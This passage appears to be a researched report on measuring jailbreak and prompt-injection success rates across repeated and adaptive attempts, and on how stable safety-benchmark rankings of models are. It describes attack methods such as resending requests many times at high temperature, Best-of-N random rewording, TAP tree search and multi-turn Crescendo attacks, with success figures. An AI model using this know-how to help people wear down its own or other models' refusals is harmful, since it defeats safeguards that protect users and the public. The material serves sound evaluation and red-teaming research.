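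Repeating a request unchanged can work nearly as well as using a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B the 160 requests whose harmfulness they had questioned, unaltered and 50 times each, and reached an ASR of 83%. In an earlier study of the same model, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% with about as many attempts, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, and the temperature of 2.0 was far above normal, so the 83% probably overstates what an ordinary user could get by asking again.

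Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, repeated the exercise at a temperature of 0.8, the default in a popular program for running models locally. They sent 50 plain requests to Llama 2 7B. With one response per request, the ASR was 0%. With 100 responses per request, it was 50% according to a language-model judge, about 42% according to one researcher's informal reading, and 100% according to a cruder judge that only checked for refusal phrases.

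The gap between those judges points to a problem with the at-least-once rule. A judge that is accurate enough to score one response per prompt may be too inaccurate to score a hundred. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, a request that never draws a harmful answer still has a 63% chance of counting as a success after 100 attempts (own arithmetic).

### Attempt counts in system cards

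Developers have begun to publish success rates at several attempt counts, mostly for prompt injection, where an attacker may well have many chances. These figures show the same unevenness in much stronger models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt on every case had a 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been about 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100 (own arithmetic). The actual rate is close to this at ten attempts but far lower at 100, presumably because attacks had already succeeded on most of the vulnerable cases by then and the rest were much harder.

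In the February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6, attack success rates varied widely by setting. According to VentureBeat, when the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt (own arithmetic). In a constrained coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts.

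Newer models do much better, but a success rate at one number of attempts isn't enough to predict how they would do against a longer attack. The Decoder reports that after 15 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark, the attack success rate was 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5. It was 2.6% for Mythos 5, which had the best result to date when Anthropic published its system card. If Opus 5's 2.0% consists of cases that fail every time, as in model B, the rate will still be 2.0% after 100 attempts. If every case carries the same small risk, as in model A, it will be about 12.6% (own arithmetic). Publishing the one-attempt rate alongside the 15-attempt rate would help distinguish these two possibilities.

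The cards also use different units. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 reports both a rate per attempt and a rate per scenario, which VentureBeat explains as the share of environments where at least one attempt worked. Without safeguards and with thinking on, attackers hijacked the browser agent in 31.5% of attempts. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gives a robustness score against known attacks, where higher is better. Subtracting that score from 100% would not make it comparable with either of Anthropic's rates, because the attacks and the number of attempts also differ.

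### Predicting many attempts from a few

Running a thousand attempts on every prompt is expensive, so it would be useful to predict the result from a smaller number. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, propose a method called SABER. It assumes that the prompts' probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, α and β. When α is small, many prompts are crowded near zero risk. For large k, the share of prompts that have survived every attempt is then approximately

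1 − ASR at k ≈ c × k^(−α)

where c is a constant that depends on α and β. Each doubling of the budget removes the same fraction of the surviving prompts. A tester makes n attempts on every prompt, estimates α from the number of successes on each, and extends the curve from the measured point to a larger budget N:

ASR at N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR at n) × (n/N)^α

For example, if 60% of prompts have failed within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the formula predicts about 80% after 1,000 (own arithmetic).

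Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests with three attacks, two models (Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. With 100 attempts per request, SABER's predictions of the ASR at 1,000 attempts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. Treating each request's observed success rate as its true probability gave an average error of 12.04 points. That method assigns zero probability to a request with no successes in 100 attempts, although the true probability may be one in 500. SABER's largest error was 6.05 points, when it predicted 82.5% and the true ASR was 88.6%. Six of the twelve true values were above 97%, which left little room to overestimate them.

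The method assumes that attempts are independent, so it does not apply to an attacker that learns from the target's replies. It also assumes that risk varies across prompts according to a Beta distribution. This distribution cannot represent a group of prompts that the model never fails on, so the predicted ASR always rises towards 100% with more attempts. If half the prompts carry a 2% risk per attempt and the other half none, the true ASR levels off at 50%, and the formula will eventually overshoot it. A similar overshoot may have occurred with Opus 4.5. A Beta curve fitted to its results at one and ten attempts would reach about 86% at 100 attempts (own arithmetic), but the actual figure was 63%. However, the curve is based on only two points, and the benchmark's attempts may not have been independent.

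Feng and colleagues also found a real example of a reversal like the one between models A and B, but with two attacks on the same model. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes random changes to the text did worse on one attempt than a trained attack called ADV-LLM, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

A developer with many users faces a related problem. No one may send the same prompt a thousand times, but a million people will send different ones, and the developer wants to know whether any of them will get a dangerous answer. If each of n prompts goes to the model once, the chance of at least one such answer is

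1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The few riskiest prompts can dominate this product. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore forecast the largest probabilities rather than the average. They measure p for each prompt in a small test set and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). Under extreme-value theory, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score should fall roughly linearly as the score rises, for the highest scores. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

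Researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk posed by any prompt in a set of 90,000. For requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-hundred risk, but not to choose between two similar models. Each forecast depends on just ten of the 900 prompts, so a different test set can change it noticeably. It also assumes that users send prompts like those in the test set and do not adapt.

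### Adapting and retrying with the same budget

Many papers that compare adaptive attacks with single prompts allow the adaptive attack more attempts, then attribute the whole improvement to adaptation. *AutoAdv* (2025), for example, reports success rates of 86% for five-turn attacks and 35% for single-turn attacks, and attributes the difference to the attacker's use of feedback. Five independent attempts with a 35% chance each would succeed 88% of the time (own arithmetic). Real retries would succeed somewhat less often, because this calculation assumes that every request is equally likely to succeed. Even so, the comparison cannot show that the conversation helped.

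Google researchers compared adaptation with fresh starts much more directly in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). An attacker model had up to ten turns for each of 100 harmful queries and could see which of its earlier attempts had failed. The researchers ran 20 seeds per query and calculated how often the attacker would have succeeded with independent fresh starts instead. Fresh starts beat adaptation at every length above one turn, even after the researchers improved the attacker's instructions, which raised its first-turn success rate from 20% to 26%. When the attacker could also see attempts from other runs, adaptation won by a negligible margin. The fresh-start calculation treats observed success rates as true probabilities, which tends to underestimate the benefit of retrying, so the advantage of retrying was probably somewhat larger than reported.

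The small experiment by Jain and colleagues had the opposite result, with only the attackers that had access to earlier attempts and replies succeeding. One likely reason is the difference in how often first attempts worked. Google's attacker had at least a 20% chance of success on its first attempt. In the tests by Jain and colleagues, first attempts almost never succeeded, so repeating them added little.

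He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, compared 11 attacks at equal numbers of calls to the target, up to 100 per request. One was TAP, the tree search from Franco's study, which adapts to the target's answers. Another was Best-of-N, which changes the request at random without using those answers. Against Llama-3.1-8B, TAP had the higher success rate after five calls (60.5%, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N), but Best-of-N was ahead after 100 (96.0%, compared with 91.5% for TAP).

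The result depended heavily on the target. These are the success rates after 100 calls on 200 requests:

| Target | Best-of-N (random changes) | TAP (adaptive) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.0% | 91.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0% | 94.5% |
| gpt-oss, two models | 92.0% and 71.0% | 58.0% and 22.5% |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 85.0% |

GPT-4o was the safest of the five models under random changes, but one of the gpt-oss models was the safest under TAP. He and colleagues used an attacker with only 7 billion parameters, and a more capable one would probably make better use of feedback. A fixed set of prompts can also be a severe test for some models. In their results, one set of eight hand-written templates, tried once each, had an average ASR of 90.7%, compared with 70.3% for TAP with 100 calls.

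Some adaptive attacks include a good deal of retrying. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested five conversational attacks with their original budgets of up to 50 exchanges, then with a common limit of ten exchanges and no restarts. Across four target models, the success rates of the three attacks that restart or backtrack when a conversation goes badly fell by between 12 and 36 percentage points. The other two changed by at most 7.5 points. Against GPT-5, Chain of Attack fell from 81.1% to 45.9%, while Crescendo, which steers a single conversation gradually, went from 24.1% to 24.8%.

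Zhang and colleagues also compared repeating a single strategy with using a different strategy from a prepared pool in each run. The single strategy had high success rates within the first few runs, and the pool eventually caught up. Random variation between conversations seems to have provided about as much variety as deliberate planning. Both attackers still responded to the target within each conversation, so this result applies only to the choice of strategy and does not show that feedback was useless.

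### The control that separates the two

To find out how much of a fall comes from adaptation, a tester needs three runs with the same requests, target settings, judge and number of calls to the target:

- Plain retries resend the original request k times.
- Blind attacks have the attacker model write k new prompts without seeing any of the target's replies.
- Adaptive attacks let the same attacker see the replies and revise.

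The difference between plain retries and blind attacks is the effect of the attacker's wording, and the difference between blind and adaptive attacks is the effect of adaptation. A ten-turn conversation should be compared with ten separate opening messages, since both use ten calls. Results at every budget up to k are worth reporting, because the curves for two attacks can cross, as they did for TAP and Best-of-N.

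Nguyen and colleagues recommend plain retries as a control, and Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a new jailbreak scored on its best of k attempts should have to beat them. But plain retries are not enough to isolate adaptation, since an attacker model may succeed by writing well rather than by reading the replies. The blind control, in which the attacker doesn't see the replies, is rarer. Examples are the history-free runs by Jain and colleagues and Google's calculation for repeated first turns.

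Where a study has no such control, the success rate per attempt still limits how much repetition could have contributed. The share of requests that succeed at least once in k attempts cannot exceed k times the average rate per attempt. In Franco's tests of Opus 4.8, fixed attacks succeeded in 0.17% of attempts. Tree search could make up to 36 attempts, which at that rate would have succeeded on at most about 6% of requests, but it reached 8.5%. For Fable 5, the limit is about 1.4%, and tree search reached 5.0% (own arithmetic). Better prompts must account for the rest, whether or not feedback helped the attacker write them.

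The same check gives weaker evidence of adaptation in the 945 main runs by Jain and colleagues. Fifteen independent attempts at Gemini's first-round rate of 1.0% would give about 14%, close to its final 16.8%. For Opus, a constant risk of 0.55% per attempt would give the final 7.9%, and would also produce no successful attacks in the 315 first rounds about 18% of the time (own arithmetic). Both calculations assume that every run carried the same risk, which favours retrying as the explanation. Even so, the totals are compatible with attackers who learned very little.

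## How is the stability of a model ranking measured?

Ranking stability is the degree to which models keep their order when the test, attack, judge or sample changes. If every model's safety score falls by about the same amount under attack, the order does not change, and someone who only wants to pick the safest model can test them with or without the attack. Researchers measure stability in several ways, and the same two rankings can look much more stable by one measure than by another.

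### Five models ranked twice

Suppose five models, V to Z, have the following invented safety rates on a static test and after an adaptive attack.

| Model | Static score | Static rank | Score after attack | Rank after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 99 | 1 | 80 | 2 |
| W | 98 | 2 | 60 | 4 |
| X | 97 | 3 | 70 | 3 |
| Y | 96 | 4 | 85 | 1 |
| Z | 95 | 5 | 50 | 5 |

Five models form ten pairs. V ranks above W on both tests, so the order of that pair is unchanged. Y rises from fourth on the static test to first after the attack, which reverses its order with V, W and X. W and X also swap places. The order therefore stays the same for six pairs and reverses for four.

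The inversion rate is the share of pairs whose order reverses, here 40%. Kendall's tau (τ) takes the number of agreeing pairs, C, subtracts the number of reversed pairs, D, and divides by the total for n models:

τ = (C − D) / [n(n − 1)/2] = (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for exactly opposite ones, and 0 when as many pairs reverse as agree. If there are no ties, every pair either agrees or reverses, so

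inversion rate = (1 − τ)/2

In the example this gives (1 − 0.2)/2, or 40% again. The conversion helps when reading papers, because tau tends to sound lower than the matching share of agreeing pairs. A tau of 0.8 means that 10% of pairs reverse, and a tau of 0.5 means that 25% do. For example, on SSP-Bench's test of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, Deniz and colleagues report a tau of 0.649 between static and dynamic rankings, which agree on 82.1% of 190 pairs. *EvalBuilder* (2026), which examines whether language models can build efficient substitutes for existing benchmarks, reports the share of agreeing pairs directly, as "pairwise accuracy".

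Spearman's rho (ρ) uses the difference d between each model's two ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

The five differences are 1, 2, 0, 3 and 0. Their squares add up to 14, so rho is 1 − 84/120, or 0.3.

Rho squares the changes in rank, so one long move lowers it more than several short ones. If Z had jumped from last place to first and the others had kept their order, four pairs would still have reversed and tau would still be 0.2, but rho would be 0. If the top three had finished in reverse order and the bottom two had swapped, tau would again be 0.2, but rho would be 0.5 (own arithmetic). Rho also tends to be further from zero than tau on the same data (in the over-refusal comparison, for example, rho was 0.824), so a rho from one paper is not comparable with a tau from another.

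Top-k overlap is the share of the best k models on one test that are also among the best k on the other. In the example, it is zero for the top model, one half for the top two, and two thirds for the top three. The last figure is only slightly above chance. With five models, any two top-three lists must share at least one model, and random rankings would share 1.8 on average (own arithmetic).

With more than two rankings, a tester can also report the mean and standard deviation of each model's rank. The mean alone does not show how much a model's rank varies. In the example, W and X both have a mean rank of 3, but X was third both times, while W was second and then fourth.

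### Ties

Saturated tests produce ties, and the inversion rate can then no longer be calculated from tau as (1 − tau)/2. Suppose that V, W and X had all scored 98 on the static test. Three of the ten pairs would then have no static order. Of the other seven, four agree with the order after the attack and three reverse, so the plain tau is 0.1. The formula would give an inversion rate of 45%, but the actual rate is 30% of all pairs, or 43% of the pairs that both tests put in order.

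The plain tau also has a lower ceiling here. Even if the other seven pairs all agreed, it could not exceed 0.7. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), a paper on evaluating language models from repeated attempts, recommends a corrected version called tau-b:

τ_b = (C − D) / √[(n₀ − n₁)(n₀ − n₂)]

Here n₀ is the total number of pairs, n₁ is the number tied in the first ranking and n₂ is the number tied in the second. For the tied example, tau-b is 1/√(7 × 10), or 0.12. If all seven untied pairs agreed, it would be 0.84, because tau-b reaches 1 only if the two rankings have the same ties.

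Some researchers break ties by a rule instead. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, lists tied models in the same fixed order in both rankings. Two models that tie on both tests then count as an agreeing pair, although neither test distinguishes them. Exact ties were rare in that study, so the rule made little difference, but it could raise the apparent agreement a lot on a safety test where many models score 100%.

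### Score gaps and the top of the list

Near-ties are a bigger problem than exact ties because no formula corrects for them. Tau, rho and the inversion rate depend only on the order of the scores, so a pair separated by half a point counts as much as one separated by thirty.

The low tau in the example depends heavily on small differences in the static test. Raising Y's static score from 96 to 99.5, which is seven answers on a test of 200 prompts, would make Y first on both tests. Only W and X would still reverse, and tau would rise from 0.2 to 0.8. Getting the same tau by changing Y's score after the attack would require lowering it from 85 to below 60, which is more than 50 answers out of 200 (own arithmetic).

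Real leaderboards have gaps this small. On the static safety leaderboard that Deniz and colleagues used for comparison, the models ranked fourth to tenth all scored between 96.9% and 97.5%. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored the same models with three versions of the prompts, and some models moved by up to seven positions in the overall ranking. In the crowded middle of the table, a score change of 0.01 to 0.02 was enough to move a model several places. The mean tau between versions was 0.683 for the overall score, but the strongest and weakest groups stayed clearly apart under all three versions.

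Tau also gives every position the same weight. Among 20 models, a swap between first and second place lowers tau from 1 to 0.989, and so does a swap between 19th and 20th (own arithmetic). Someone choosing a model to deploy cares about the first swap and probably not the second. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found this problem when ranking prompts by how well they worked, rather than models by how safe they were, with different random seeds. Rank correlations were fairly high, but the top prompt often changed from one seed to the next. Top-k overlap catches such changes, although it too ignores the gaps between scores. If the third and fourth models are nearly tied, a single answer can change the top-3 overlap.

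The mean and standard deviation of each model's rank show that models in the middle of a ranking change position more often than models at the ends. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) ranked 13 open-weight models under 20 combinations of prompt set and scoring method, with rank 1 for the least safe. Gemma 2 always ranked between 11th and 13th. Two models that other developers had deliberately modified to remove refusal behaviour always ranked between first and fourth. The seven models with mean ranks from 5.9 to 10.5 had standard deviations of 1.30 to 2.57. The ranks of the least stable model, which was fine-tuned for finance, spanned nine positions.

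If the ranks had been random each time, every model's rank would have had a standard deviation of about 3.7 (own arithmetic). So the finance model's position was far from random, but one ranking would have been a poor guide to it. Ranks in the middle vary more than ranks at the ends partly because a model in the middle can move either up or down.

### Repeatability and agreement

A low tau between a static and a dynamic ranking has at least two possible explanations. Adaptive attacks may change the order of the models, or one of the tests may be too noisy to reproduce its own ranking. To tell these apart, a tester needs to measure how closely two runs of the same procedure agree (repeatability), as well as how closely the two procedures agree with each other.

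*BenchBrowser* (2026), a tool for checking what benchmarks measure, includes two controls of this kind. The first ranks the models on two independent samples of equal size from the same test and computes tau between the rankings. The second compares a small sample with the full test to find how much the smaller size alone would reduce agreement.

Low repeatability puts a limit on the agreement that anyone can expect to observe. Suppose that a run of a test puts a given pair of models in the correct order with probability q, where the correct order is the one that an endlessly long version of the test would give. Two independent runs agree if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability q² + (1 − q)². They disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). Subtracting one from the other gives the expected tau between runs if every pair has the same q:

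expected repeatability = (2q − 1)²

Longer tests have a higher q for any pair of models that truly differ. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for machine learning on tables that contain text, derives the expected tau between two independent benchmarks of equal size and shows that this value approaches 1 as the benchmarks grow.

If two different tests have the same correct order and their errors are independent, the expected tau between them is (2q₁ − 1)(2q₂ − 1). For example, if a saturated static test orders 70% of pairs correctly (q₁ = 0.7) and a dynamic test orders 95% correctly (q₂ = 0.95), their repeatabilities are 0.16 and 0.81, and the expected agreement between them is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 (own arithmetic). A reader who saw only the 0.36 might conclude that the attack had changed the models' order, although both tests would give the same order if they were long enough.

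In practice q varies from pair to pair, and the formula becomes an upper limit:

expected agreement ≤ √(repeatability of test 1 × repeatability of test 2)

A similar rule applies to ordinary correlations. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) states that a noisy measurement's correlation with any predictor cannot exceed the square root of the measurement's reliability, though observed correlations may occasionally exceed this limit in finite samples.

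The standard correction for unreliability divides the observed agreement by the limit to estimate what the agreement would have been without noise. It works badly when the reliabilities are themselves rough estimates. *Measured or Real?* (2026) applied it to two measures taken while training image classifiers, using two training runs. In 70 of 100 image classes, the corrected correlation fell outside the range from −1 to 1, which is impossible for a true correlation. The correction helps when reliability is well estimated. In a simulation with 500 units, it cut the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. A safety study with a dozen models and two runs is much closer to the image-classifier case, so it would do better to report the uncorrected agreement beside the repeatability of each test.

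High repeatability is not evidence that a test measures safety, since counting an arbitrary word in the models' answers would be repeatable too. Measured repeatability also depends on what the tester repeats. Resampling the models' answers to the same prompts captures less of the variation than writing new prompts does. Rerunning an adaptive attack also captures the variation due to chance in the attack itself.

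*Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) measures agreement between procedures by changing one part of its benchmark at a time. The benchmark ranks language models by how well they resist 210 attacks written by players of an online game, set in ten scenarios involving AI agents. When the researchers replaced the scenarios and had a language model adapt the attacks to fit, rho with the original ranking was 0.75. When they had the attacks adapted back to the original scenarios, rho was only 0.57. The attacks had become weaker during adaptation, and the researchers conclude that attack quality affects the ranking more than the choice of scenario does.

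They add that about 97% of random rankings would have a rho below 0.75, and about 90% would have one below 0.57. These percentages fit a comparison of seven models, not the full 34 in the study. With 34, chance would almost never produce a rho as high as 0.57 (own arithmetic). The same coefficient can therefore be weak or strong evidence, depending on the number of models. Even with fifteen models, the standard error of a rank correlation is about 0.27 when the true value is near zero, according to *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026).

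### The SSP-Bench quality score

Deniz and colleagues combine repeatability and score gaps in one number. They run the SSP-Bench pipeline three times, rank the models on each edition, and average tau over the three pairs of rankings. The stability score rescales this average to run from 0 to 1:

Stab = (1 + τ)/2

Without ties, the stability score is the share of model pairs that two runs rank in the same order, or 1 minus the inversion rate. A score of 0.5 means no correlation rather than moderate stability. SSP-Bench's safety test has a stability score of 0.966, which corresponds to a tau of 0.932 and an inversion rate of 3.4%.

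The discrimination score, Disc, is the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than a threshold, normally one percentage point. In the five-model example it is 0.6 for the static test, where neighbouring models are exactly one point apart, and 1.0 after the attack. The quality score is the harmonic mean of the two:

Q = 2 × Stab × Disc / (Stab + Disc)

For SSP-Bench's safety test, Disc is 0.942 and Q is 0.954.

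Deniz and colleagues chose the harmonic mean so that Q would be near zero if either discrimination or stability was poor. This works for discrimination but not for stability. A benchmark that ranked models at random in each edition, but always with wide gaps between them, would have a Stab of about 0.5 and a Q of about 0.67. With three runs, Stab cannot fall below one third, because at least two of the three runs must agree on the order of any pair of models (own arithmetic). Using tau itself, with negative values set to zero, would avoid the problem.

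The one-point threshold is also rather low. SSP-Bench's safety test has 1,768 prompts, so the standard error of the difference between two models that score about 90% is about one point if their failures are unrelated (own arithmetic). A gap just over the threshold could easily be noise. Raising the threshold to three points lowers Disc from 0.942 to 0.826 for safety, and from 0.859 to 0.623 for hallucination, where many models have similar scores.

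Stability scores for different tests can also reflect different sources of variation. Each of the three safety runs generated new prompts from the source material, while each privacy run only filled the same kind of template with different random choices. The privacy test's Stab of 0.978 is close to the safety test's, but the privacy test could vary less between runs.

Part of SSP-Bench's stability comes from how it selects prompts. The pipeline favours prompts on which models' results differ, since a prompt that every model refuses doesn't help rank them. On safety, random subsets of the same candidate prompts had an average Stab of 0.945 and a Disc of 0.852, both lower than for the selected set. The drawback is that gaps between models will tend to be larger on the selected prompts than on an ordinary sample of harmful requests.

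*Benchmark^2* (2026) also defines a stability score, but leaves tau on its original scale and calls anything above 0.7 high, which corresponds to 0.85 on the SSP-Bench scale. *Benchmark^2* draws 100 samples from the existing test instead of generating new editions, then averages tau over all pairs of the resulting rankings.

### Resampling the prompts

Drawing samples from a finished test in this way is called the bootstrap, and it takes much less computation than running the test again. For a test of n prompts, the tester draws n of them at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The tester then rescores and reranks the models on that draw, and repeats the process perhaps 1,000 times. The reversal rate for a pair of models is the share of draws in which their original order is reversed.

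All models should be scored on the same draw of prompts, since otherwise a model could move up because it was given easier prompts. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) does this and reports the share of draws in which each model keeps its exact position. *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care* (2018) applies the same idea only to first place and counts how often the winner stays first.

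The bootstrap reflects the size of the gaps between models, which tau leaves out. Suppose the static test in the five-model example had 200 prompts, and W failed 4 and X failed 6, with no failed prompt in common. X would beat W in about 21% of draws, and the two would tie in another 11%. V and Y, which failed 2 and 8 prompts, would reverse in only about 1.5% of draws. After the attack, W and X are ten points apart, and with unrelated failures on 200 prompts they would also reverse in about 1.5% of draws (own arithmetic). The order of W and X is therefore fairly secure after the attack but was almost undetermined in the static test, so calling this pair "reversed" overstates the conflict between the tests.

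A tester can also measure how stable a reversal between two rankings is by repeatedly resampling the prompts for both and counting how often they still disagree about a pair of models. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) did this for two ways of comparing how well models' confidence matches their accuracy. Of 720 comparisons, 265 showed a reversal, but only 122 of these persisted in at least 95% of resamples. Large changes in rank tend to be more stable. In the cybersecurity audit, each of the 35 moves of three or more places kept its direction in at least 97.7% of resamples, although the exact order of neighbouring models was often unclear.

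Some published "reversal rates" are defined differently. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) scored six models with 12 differently worded judge prompts, and counted a draw as a reversal for a pair of models if any two wordings ordered them differently. The rate for GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 83.6%. In the original data, GLM-5 scored as less safe under nine of the 12 wordings and Sonnet under two, with a tie under one (own count). Because one disagreement among the 12 wordings is enough to count as a reversal, a high rate is compatible with a fairly consistent order.

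The ordinary bootstrap is unreliable when models are nearly tied, which is when testers most want to use it. Hall and Miller (2009), in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking*, proved that it generally fails to recover the true variability of a rank in such cases, however large the sample. It fails because every draw comes from the observed data, in which one of the models is ahead by luck. If two models are equally safe, the winner should change in half of all repeated tests, but the bootstrap reversal rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50%, and it will be below 5% in one test out of ten (own arithmetic, for a large test). A low reversal rate is therefore some evidence of a real difference, but it is not the probability that the order is wrong.

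Hall and Miller address this by drawing fewer prompts than the test contains. Drawing 50 from a test of 200 doubles the noise in each draw but leaves the average gap between the models unchanged, so near-ties look more like ties. The tester must choose the size of the draw, and there is no simple rule for doing so. *An improvement of Tukey's HSD with application to ranking institutions* (2017) advises against using the bootstrap for ranks at all, because its intervals are too short when the institutions are close in performance.

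Another solution is to derive the ranks from score differences, as in *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024). The tester calculates confidence intervals for all the differences together, then counts how many models are clearly better than a given model and how many are clearly worse. If the data after the attack separated every pair except V and Y, both would rank "1 to 2", X would be third, W fourth and Z fifth. This method remains valid with any number of ties. It is also easier to explain, since it gives a range of ranks when the order is uncertain.

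Resampling prompts measures only the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. Zhang collected one response per request, so the study's reversal rates don't include the randomness of the models' answers. Bazinska and colleagues kept the attacks fixed and resampled five repeated scores for each one. Their intervals therefore exclude uncertainty from the choice of attacks, although most of the ranking stayed the same when they selected the attacks in other ways. An adaptive test has no common list of prompts to resample. The tester can resample the starting goals instead, keeping each model's whole attack with its goal, but needs to run the attacks again to measure how much of the ranking was due to the attacker's luck.

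## Do models keep their order when the test becomes dynamic?

Published studies report anything from almost no agreement between static and dynamic safety rankings to fairly strong agreement. The lowest figure, a Kendall's tau of −0.016, comes from the SSP-Bench safety test by Deniz and colleagues and is no better than chance, but it depends heavily on five models from one family. Similarly, three Amazon models were involved in most of the reordering in a comparison by Cisco.

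### How SSP-Bench builds a new test

Deniz and colleagues build each edition in two phases. In the first, a language model writes prompts from real incidents and rewrites existing prompts in eight ways that change the wording but keep the harmful intent. A panel of three models, one each from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, tries the candidate prompts, and the prompt-writing model uses the results to make the next batch harder or easier. Eight rounds produced 4,656 candidates for the safety test.

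In the second phase, a larger panel of older Gemma, Llama and Qwen models answers every candidate. A selection rule then scores each candidate on its difficulty, its distance from existing prompts and other candidates, and its separability, which has the largest weight. Separability is p(1 − p), where p is the share of panel models that give an acceptable answer. It is highest, at 0.25, when half the models pass, and zero when all pass or all fail. The final safety test has 1,768 prompts, 830 from the incidents and 938 from rewriting.

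Deniz and colleagues ran the finished test on twenty-four other models. Some labels in the results are misleading, since "GPT-5" is GPT-5 mini and "Gemini 3" is Gemini 3 Flash. For the static ranking, they used aiXamine, a leaderboard that all three had helped create. Its safety score is the average of nine existing tests.

### Refusal and moderation in one average

The models' rankings on the leaderboard and on the new prompts were almost uncorrelated (tau = −0.016), but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.394 to 0.360, so the data are compatible with a moderate correlation in either direction. Among the 14 models in the main results, the best and worst were 13.7 points apart on the leaderboard and 47.7 points apart on the new prompts. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, Grok 4, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3 all scored at least 93% on the leaderboard but 70% or less on the new prompts. Qwen3.5-27B rose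 from last place on the leaderboard to third on the new prompts.

Tau with the leaderboard was between −0.18 and 0.18 for each of ten kinds of harm, so no single kind of harmful request was responsible for the weak agreement. The other three tests in SSP-Bench agreed much better with their static counterparts, with a tau of 0.649 for over-refusal, 0.567 for hallucination and about 0.40 for privacy (own calculation).

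Deniz and colleagues attribute the low safety figure to "construct mixing", by which they mean that the leaderboard's safety score averages tests of two different things. Seven of its nine tests measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, and the other two use moderation tools to check the model's output for harmful language. When they kept only the seven refusal tests, tau with the new ranking rose to 0.670 (interval 0.478 to 0.841). At a tau of 0.670, about one in six pairs of models changes order.

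The moderation tests make up two ninths of the average, but they can determine a model's rank if most models score close to the maximum on the refusal tests. The Qwen 3.5 models scored about 42% on one of the moderation tests. If Qwen3.5-27B averaged 98% on the refusal tests and scored 42% on each moderation test, its overall score would be (7 × 98 + 2 × 42)/9, or 85.6% (own arithmetic). That matches its score on the leaderboard, where it ranked last of the 14 models.

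The reason the Qwen models did so badly on moderation is less clear. Deniz and colleagues suggest that models that often refuse produce little text for the moderation tools to score. But a refusal contains nothing harmful, so it should pass. The tools may instead have scored the models' reasoning. In the privacy test, Qwen 3.5 models sometimes listed personal data in a visible reasoning section and then left it out of the final answer. If they reason about harmful requests in the same way, a moderation tool could flag the reasoning even when the answer is a refusal.

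### How well the diagnosis holds up

The near-zero correlation depends on which models are compared. Excluding the four Gemma 3 models from the published scores reproduces the −0.016, with 20 models and 190 pairs. Also excluding the five Qwen 3.5 models raises tau to 0.47. The table shows tau between the full leaderboard average and the new test for several groups of models. All rows except the second and last are this report's own calculations.

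| Models compared | Number | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| All models tested | 24 | −0.10 |
| All except Gemma 3 (the published figure) | 20 | −0.016 |
| Models in the main results | 14 | 0.14 |
| All except Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 | 15 | 0.47 |
| Models matched with the HELM Safety leaderboard | 10 | 0.47 |

Three of the 14 models in the main results have the same static score after rounding. Counting them as tied lowers that tau from 0.14 to 0.11.

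These figures support part of the diagnosis. The Qwen 3.5 models refuse a lot and score badly on moderation, so a mixed average would be expected to misplace them. But among the 15 remaining models, even the mixed average ordered 73% of pairs the same way as the new test, so the result does not show that static safety rankings in general fail to predict performance on new prompts.

The agreement between the refusal tests and the new prompts looks more robust. Deniz and colleagues repeated the analysis separately for the incident-based and the rewritten prompts, apparently with all 24 models, since the p-values fit that number. Tau for the refusal average was 0.732 on the incident-based prompts and 0.735 on the rewritten ones. For the moderation average it was 0.004 and 0.036, so moderation scores seem unrelated to performance on the new test rather than opposed to it.

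A check against a second leaderboard, Stanford's HELM Safety, gives the diagnosis little support. Across the ten models matched between the two, HELM's full average had a tau of 0.600 with the new test, while its refusal tests alone had 0.511. If mixing were the main problem there, dropping the other tests should have raised the agreement. The difference is only two of the 45 pairs of models, so it isn't strong evidence against the diagnosis either.

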